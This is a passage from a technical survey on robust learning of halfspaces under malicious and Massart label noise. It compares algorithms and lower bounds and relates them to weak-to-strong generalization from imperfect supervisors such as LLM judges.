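The student reweights the sample once and minimises a weighted hinge loss. The proof depends on a condition that Kunal Talwar introduced in 2020, which requires nearly every genuine example to have many neighbours. For any given hyperplane, an example's neighbours are the genuine examples at almost the same distance from it, on the same side relative to their labels. Because each cluster is narrow compared with γ, these neighbours make up a constant share p of the genuine examples. If w misclassifies an example, it also misclassifies the neighbours or barely classifies them correctly. Each neighbour then pulls w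 towards w* with strength at least γ, for a total of about pγ.

After reweighting, the average squared component in any direction is of order γ², because the cluster centres are within 2γ of the origin. The false examples can therefore pull with a total strength of order √ρ·γ. The neighbours' pull is also proportional to γ, so this factor cancels, and the neighbours outweigh the false examples whenever √ρ is below a constant times p. Talwar's analysis did not use reweighting, so a false example could pull with a strength of order 1, and the tolerable noise rate was only of order γ.

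The margin has to grow with log(1/ε), where ε is the target error, to keep the share of examples with too few neighbours, which lie in the tails of a cluster, below ε. Gaussian clusters never have a strict margin because their tails cross every hyperplane, but Shen also gives a version that requires only the cluster centres to be far enough from the target hyperplane.

These results do not contradict the Kearns–Li limit, whose proof requires two possible targets that disagree on only a small share of inputs, about ρ. No such pair exists under Shen's conditions. A log-concave cluster has no gap, so a hyperplane with a margin cannot pass through it, and two possible targets that disagree must do so on whole clusters. Each cluster contains at least 1/64 of the inputs, so the adversary needs a noise rate of at least 1/65, or about 1.5%, to make wrong labels as common as correct ones on a whole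 cluster.

The limit on the number of clusters is essential. Li (2026) proved in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* that with about 1/ρ clusters, no learner can guarantee an error below ½·ρ/(1 − ρ), even with a margin. The same bound holds for randomised predictions without any assumptions.

### Raising the constant

The constant 2⁻³² is so small partly because Shen did not try to optimise it. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, tolerate a noise rate of 2⁻²⁸ and estimate that more careful constants would allow 2⁻⁹ divided by the square of the number of clusters, or about one in two million for 64 clusters. Their algorithm is for halfspaces with only k nonzero weights, and the number of examples it needs grows as k²·log⁵(d) instead of in proportion to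 d.

Li attributes another part of the problem to the use of squares. If a few genuine clusters lie far from the rest, the adversary can hide false examples among them, and no reweighting based only on squares can single out the false examples. Li's algorithm instead bounds the average of ⟨v, x⟩^(2t), which limits the pull to order ρ^(1−1/(2t)). Ignoring a factor that grows with t, this is 1% for squares (t = 1) and 0.1% for fourth powers (t = 2) when ρ = 0.01%. The algorithm runs in time n^O(t) and tolerates a noise rate of at most p/4, so the tolerated rate cannot approach one half.

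Li also proved that a method that checks a fixed number of moments only once needs a margin that grows with log(1/ε). Shen expects that running the algorithm in phases, as Awasthi and colleagues did, would remove this requirement, and Li's result does not rule that out.

### Reaching the exact optimum for Gaussian inputs

The algorithms described so far guarantee an error only within a constant factor of the noise rate. Other recent work removes this factor for Gaussian inputs, even under nasty noise, but requires much more computation. It builds on a method for adversarial label noise that fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels and predicts its sign. When the adversary can also change inputs, one false example far from the origin can ruin the fit, because polynomials grow without limit.

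*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that filters the inputs first. Some polynomial p* approximates the target's labels, so p*(x)² − 1 is close to zero on most Gaussian inputs. The student does not know p*, but it can remove examples until every low-degree polynomial with a small average absolute value under the Gaussian also has a small average on the sample. p* can then be large on only a few of the remaining false examples. The resulting error is 2ρ + s for any allowance s > 0, which is optimal for fixed predictions.

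The filter also helps when most examples are false, provided the adversary only adds examples and removes none. If a third of the sample is genuine and some halfspace fits 95% of the whole sample, the student's error is at most about 3 × 5% = 15%, since the 5% that doesn't fit might all be genuine.

*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, September 2026) reduced the error to ρ + s with randomised predictions. For Gaussian inputs and a single halfspace, the running time is about d^(1/s²), similar to that under adversarial label noise. The paper also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for any class of finite VC dimension when the student has an ERM procedure and unlabelled inputs from the true distribution. This answers a question Blanc left open in April and closes the gap mentioned in the previous section.

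The learner maintains a probability distribution over candidate targets and takes a majority vote under it in each round. An online learning method then shifts probability towards candidates on which the vote does badly, taking into account how much corruption each candidate would imply. For each prediction, the final hypothesis picks a round at random and uses that round's vote.

The table gives the malicious noise rate each method tolerates for target error ε. The allowance s must be smaller than ε.

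| Work | Inputs | Tolerated rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | Any | Order (ε/d)·log(d/ε) | Polynomial |
| Servedio | Margin γ | Order εγ | Polynomial |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2009 | Uniform on a sphere | Order ε²/log(d/ε) | Polynomial |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2009 | Log-concave | Order ε³/log²(d/ε) | Polynomial |
| Awasthi and colleagues; Shen, 2021 | Log-concave | Cε, for a small constant C | Polynomial |
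| Shen, 2025 | At most 64 log-concave clusters, margin of order log(1/ε)/√d | 2⁻³² | Polynomial |
| Li | Log-concave clusters with a margin | A constant that rises with t, at most p/4 | n^O(t) |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2025 | Gaussian | (ε − s)/2 | d^poly(1/s) |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2026 | Gaussian | ε − s, with randomised predictions | About d^(1/s²) |

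## What a student can recover from a supervisor barely above chance

Supervisors A to D from the first section all have an error rate of 45%, but a student can learn much more from some of them than from others. Suppose the target is a halfspace and the student knows nothing about the distribution of inputs. Predicting by coin toss gives a target error of 50% without using any labels, so a guarantee is useful only if it is below 50%.

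| Supervisor | Target error with unlimited computation | Target error in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| A: 45% wrong on every input | As low as desired | As low as desired |
| B: 41% wrong on half the inputs, 49% on the rest | As low as desired | The η + ε guarantee implies nothing below 50%, and SQ algorithms cannot guarantee less than about 22% |
| C: always wrong on a chosen 45% of inputs | 45% | 50% for SQ algorithms |
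| D: an adversary replaces 45% of examples | 40.9% | 50% for SQ algorithms |

Even an efficient student can recover the target from A. To disagree with the target on only 1% of examples, the student must reduce its error against A's labels to 45.1%. With a margin of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, ERM needs about a million labels to reach this level, and the best efficient algorithms need about 100 million.

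ERM also recovers the target from B's labels, although it may need 25 times as many of them. An efficient Massart learner guarantees only that its error on the noisy labels is at most slightly above 49%, B's noise cap. A classifier that meets this guarantee can still disagree with the target on 67% of inputs.

Even with unlimited computation, the student cannot determine the target from C's labels. In the earlier example, C labels Gaussian inputs according to a halfspace 81° away from the target. The target may lie 81° to either side of C's halfspace, and these two candidates disagree on 90% of inputs. Any prediction on those inputs is wrong for one of the candidates, so the average error over the two is at least 45%. Blanc's algorithm for adversarial label noise uses randomised predictions to come arbitrarily close to 45% for every class. The student could do equally well by asking C to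 label each new input.

D is a better supervisor than C if computation is unlimited, because the student still receives genuine examples from every region. The optimal error for randomised predictions under malicious noise is 40.9% at this rate.

Efficient SQ students cannot beat guessing with either C or D. In the hard instance that Nasser and Tiegel built for a cap of one half, the supervisor labels nearly every input correctly and the rest at random, with both labels equally likely. An adversary that may mislabel 45% of inputs can produce this instance by mislabelling only a tiny fraction of them. D's adversary can also produce it, by adding wrongly labelled examples in the randomly labelled region until both labels are equally common there. Knowing the input distribution helps only a little. For Gaussian inputs, the September 2026 algorithm from the previous section would take about d^625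 time to reach 49% error, because its allowance s would have to be 0.04.

### A bound on target error

An efficient Massart learner returns a hypothesis h with a label error of at most η + ε, so its excess over OPT is at most η − OPT + ε. As the first section showed, this excess is at least β times the target error, so

target error ≤ (η − OPT + ε)/β.

The difference η − OPT measures how uneven the supervisor's reliability is. It is zero for A, whose labels are all equally unreliable. With an average error of 45% and a cap of 46%, the bound is 0.01/0.08, or 12.5%, plus the contribution of ε. With the same average and a cap of 49%, as for B, the bound is 0.04/0.02, or 200%, which is too large to be informative. At this average, the bound reaches 50% when the cap is 47.5%.

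The 12.5% bound cannot be improved using the label error alone. If the supervisor errs with probability 46% on an eighth of the inputs and about 44.9% on the rest, a hypothesis that is wrong on exactly that eighth has a label error of 46%. The allowance ε also matters more than usual, because at a cap of 46%, an ε of one percentage point adds another 12.5 points to the bound.

Checking that a supervisor is uniform enough would be hard in practice. Estimating an average error of 45% to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 trusted labels. Ignoring constants, that is five times as many as are needed to learn a class with V = 100 directly from correct labels to an error of 5%. The cap is even harder to estimate, because the supervisor's error rate may exceed it on a kind of input too rare to appear in the sample.

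### When the cap and the average are both near one half

In the hard instances of Diakonikolas and Kane and of Nasser and Tiegel, the cap can be high, but the average error tends to zero as the dimension grows. A supervisor who is right 55% of the time has an average error of 45%, so these instances do not apply directly. A short argument, which Nasser and Tiegel do not state, extends the lower bound to this case.

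Suppose one of their instances has cap η′ and almost no noise on average, and we independently flip each label again with probability 45%. An input's flip probability changes from η′(x) to 0.45 + 0.1·η′(x), so the average is now just above 45% and the cap is 0.45 + 0.1·η′. The average of any query q over the noisier data equals the average of 0.55·q(x, y) + 0.45·q(x, −y) over the original data, which is also a single query. An SQ student that could learn from the noisier labels could therefore also learn from the original ones. On the original labels, label error and target error are almost equal, and no efficient SQ algorithm gets an error noticeably below η′.

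| Cap, for an average error of about 45% | Target error implied by η + ε, ignoring ε | Target error that efficient SQ algorithms cannot get below |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 47% | 33% | 20% |
| 48% | 75% | 30% |
| 49% | No limit | 40% |

For a cap of 46%, the two figures are close, so known algorithms are nearly optimal. The gap widens as the cap rises.

In the instance with a cap of 49%, nearly all labels are wrong with probability 45%. A similar construction works for B, whose errors are distributed differently. Half of the inputs come from a hard instance with flip probabilities of 41%, except for a vanishing share at 49%. The other half are easy to classify and have flip probabilities of 49%. An efficient SQ student cannot get the target error on the hard half below 0.08/0.18, or 44%, so it misclassifies at least 22% of all inputs.

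The hardness result based on LWE also carries over, because a student with samples can add the extra flips itself. This result covers all polynomial-time algorithms, but its unspecified small constant multiplies every figure in the last column. None of these bounds applies when the inputs are log-concave and the hyperplane passes through the origin. In that case, an efficient student can recover the target even from B.

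### Mistakes that never change

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to applying these noise models when the supervisor is itself a model or a set of rules. The supervisor is then a fixed function of the input, always wrong on some inputs and always right on others, so no random process corrupts the labels. Such a supervisor belongs with C, whose noise satisfies neither a Massart cap nor any useful Tsybakov condition.

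Statisticians sometimes assume the missing property explicitly. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, at every input, the chances of mislabeling a positive and of mislabeling a negative sum to less than one. According to the paper, this means that a noisy label must be informative at each input, not just agree with the true label on average.

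The noise models have at least three defences against this objection. The supervisor's answers may be sampled at random, the student may see only coarse features of each input, or several labellers may share the work. Each makes a label's error random in some sense, but the supervisor must still be right more often than not on every group of inputs the student can distinguish from the rest.

### Sampled answers

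A language model that samples its output can answer the same question differently on different runs, so η(x) is a genuine probability that repeated calls can estimate.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) ran one judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, nine times on each of a set of yes-or-no criteria for grading coding agents. The judge was right in most runs on 80.2% of the criteria. On the other 19.8%, a single run was right only 10.5% of the time. Some borderline criteria may be in this group by chance, but even a coin toss would be right in about 36% of runs on the criteria it mostly got wrong. The judge must therefore be wrong nearly every time on most of this group. Voting over repeated runs lowers accuracy in the group further, to 6.5% with three votes and 2.4% with seven.

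*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found a similar pattern for three models that each gave 16 responses to the same 150 questions. The most common answer was correct in 78.4% of cases, but in 12.3% the correct answer never appeared. If each response had a 17% chance of being correct, at least one of 16 would be correct 95% of the time, so the chance was probably below 17% in most of the cases where the correct answer never appeared.

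Two calls per input are enough to detect fixed mistakes if trusted labels are available. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) measures the correlation between the correctness of two calls on the same input. Both calls would be correct on 30.25% of inputs for A, 30.41% for B and 55% for C. C is therefore easy to distinguish from A and B, but distinguishing A from B would take tens of thousands of inputs.

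Even exact results from two calls would not determine the cap. A supervisor that is right 15% of the time on 1% of inputs and 55.4% of the time on the rest has the same average accuracy as B and the same correlation between calls. But on that 1% its answers are usually wrong, so no Massart cap applies.

Even a supervisor that is never wrong more than half the time on any input may not fit the Massart model. If its confidence changes smoothly, its answers approach coin tosses near the boundary between the classes. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) gives the example of labels drawn from a logistic regression model. For such a supervisor, the Massart condition requires every input to stay at least a fixed distance from the boundary, whereas the Tsybakov condition requires only that few inputs lie near it. Efficient SQ students have no useful distribution-free guarantee under the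 Tsybakov condition alone.

Chen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that uses the additional structure in such labels. The expected label must be a smooth, increasing function of ⟨w*, x⟩, but the student need not know the function. An adversary may also raise the flip probability at any input by up to ζ, even past one half. The label error then exceeds the average flip probability without the adversary by at most ζ + ε. A small ζ is enough to cover mild fixed mistakes near the boundary. Where the judge is wrong about 90% of the time, however, ζ would have to be about 0.4, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

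### Coarse features

A student that works from an input's features cannot tell apart inputs with the same features. Suppose a supervisor always mislabels the same 30% of the inputs in a group with identical features and labels the rest correctly. A label drawn at random from the group is then wrong with probability 30%, just as if the supervisor had made each mistake at random with that probability. If all inputs in each group have the same correct label, fixed mistakes look like Massart noise as long as the supervisor's error rate in every group stays below some fixed bound less than one half.

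This defence works best for a student with coarse features, but weak-to-strong generalization concerns students whose features are richer than the supervisor's. Richer features divide the inputs into smaller groups, and a group in which 30% of the labels are wrong may contain a smaller group in which all of them are.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced the setup, tested both extremes with linear classifiers trained on a model's features. In one condition, the weak model used a subset of the strong model's features, so the student could imitate all its mistakes. In another, random flips of correct labels produced mistakes that no student could predict. A third condition mixed the two. The paper concludes that the structure of the mistakes, as well as the accuracy of the labels, strongly affects what the student learns.

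Checking the condition directly requires trusted labels for every group. Lang and colleagues report that a simple rule for labelling film reviews had error rates of 11% on one class and 33% on the other. Both are below one half, but the rates for these two groups are weak evidence about smaller ones. Distinguishing a supervisor with 55% accuracy from one at chance takes about 400 trusted labels per group, or 400,000 for 1,000 groups.

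### Several labellers

In Chen and colleagues' crowdsourcing example, the flip probability of an input is the share of labellers who would mislabel it. If most labellers have the same misconception, this probability exceeds one half on the inputs it affects, which violates the Massart condition.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

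The vote was wrong on 15.7% of questions. At most half of the models can have chosen the correct answer to any of these, so labeling each one with a randomly chosen model would give a flip probability of at least one half. On 1.6% of questions every model was wrong, so the flip probability would be 1.

The supervisors in all three studies were far more accurate than 55%, but they usually still got a noticeable share of items wrong. The adversarial model covers such mistakes, but in its worst case the student does no better than the supervisor. To explain why students often do better in practice, a theory has to assume something about which mistakes the student can learn.

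### Mistakes that no candidate rule matches

The student can recover the target even if the supervisor is no better than chance on some inputs. The identity in the first section shows that a rule h has a higher label error than the target exactly when the supervisor is right on more than half of the labels where h and the target disagree. If this holds by some fixed amount for every other rule the student might choose, ERM can recover the target from enough labels, even if the supervisor always makes the same mistakes.

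Under a Massart cap, the supervisor is right on most of the inputs where a rule disagrees with the target, whatever the rule. An overall accuracy of 55% guarantees this only for rules that disagree with the target on more than 90% of inputs, because all the supervisor's mistakes could lie where the two disagree. In the example with the 81° angle, C's own labelling is a halfspace, so the student can copy every mistake. If, for each candidate halfspace, C were right on 55% of the inputs where that halfspace disagreed with the target, ERM could recover the target.

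Lang and colleagues replace the assumption of random noise with two conditions about neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same text. The student must be robust, meaning that it gives most inputs the same label as their neighbours. The data must also satisfy an expansion condition, which applies to any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs that the student might classify correctly. If the set contains a share u of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include more than a share c·u of the mislabelled ones. A robust student that learns the correct labels will then predict the right label for many inputs that the supervisor got wrong.

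Let α be the supervisor's error rate on one class, e the share of that class on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and r the share on which it is not robust. Under these conditions, the student's true error on the class is at most

e + α(1 − 3c/2) + r·2α/(1 − 2α).

The theorem applies only if the student disagrees with the supervisor or is not robust on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the class. For example, if α = 20%, c = 0.8, e = 15% and r = 0, the bound is 11%, about half the supervisor's error.

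The guarantee becomes fragile when the supervisor is near chance. At α = 45%, the last term is 9r, so lack of robustness on 5% of inputs adds 45 percentage points to the bound. With c = 0.8, the theorem requires the student to disagree with the supervisor on at most 41% of inputs. A student that corrected every mistake would disagree on 45%, so the theorem would not apply to it.

In the experiment, the supervisor labelled film reviews by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often. The student was a linear classifier trained on sentence embeddings, so it could not copy this rule exactly, as a student that sees only word counts could. Its true error was 4% on the first class, where the rule's was 11%, and 35% on the second, where the rule's was 33%. The estimated expansion was 0.85 on the first class and 0.50 on the second, and the theorem predicted an improvement only on the first.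 These estimates come from a heuristic, because finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable. The student also did better than chance on reviews that the rule left unlabelled, with errors of 16% on the first class and 29% on the second.

### Recent theories of weak-to-strong generalization

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, but training on the supervisor's labels reduces disagreement. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, with both error and disagreement measured by KL divergence. For ordinary error rates, the difference is at most the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree, so a student must disagree with C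 on at least 25% of inputs to reduce C's 45% error to 20%.

Several papers study what stops the student from copying everything the supervisor does. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the cause is early stopping. The student learns the parts of the supervisor's function that are no more complex than the target, and training ends before it learns the rest. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) lists differences in features and benign overfitting as other proposed mechanisms, and identifies conditions under which the student's error falls faster than the supervisor's as resources grow. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any such advantage, using a student with the same capacity and training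 rule as its supervisor, trained to convergence on new inputs that the supervisor labelled.

Other work attributes the effect to what the student has already learned. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the weak labels as a way to draw out features the strong model has already learned. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that improvement is possible if pre-training places the model close enough to a good solution. The student improves at first and then stops at a level set by the supervisor's bias. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor does not remove this bias, just as it does not remove fixed mistakes.

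Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of what a student can recover when predictions are numerical, errors are squared, and the student's output depends linearly on the labels. In the main case, the student inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features can express. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

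Unlabelled data are not always enough to tell which errors the student will inherit. Suppose u, z and v are independent features with values ±1, and the supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. A student that can use only u and z then learns 2u + z. If the target is u/2 + v, dropping v removes a correct term, and the student's squared error is 4.25 compared with the supervisor's 3.25. If the target is −u/2 − v, dropping v removes a harmful term, and the student's error is 8.25 compared with the supervisor's 11.25. The inputs and the supervisor's predictions are identical in both cases.

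A few trusted labels can resolve this uncertainty. Li and Cai show that the number needed to choose the best weighting of m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unknown directions, so at most four for five supervisors, however many features the student has.
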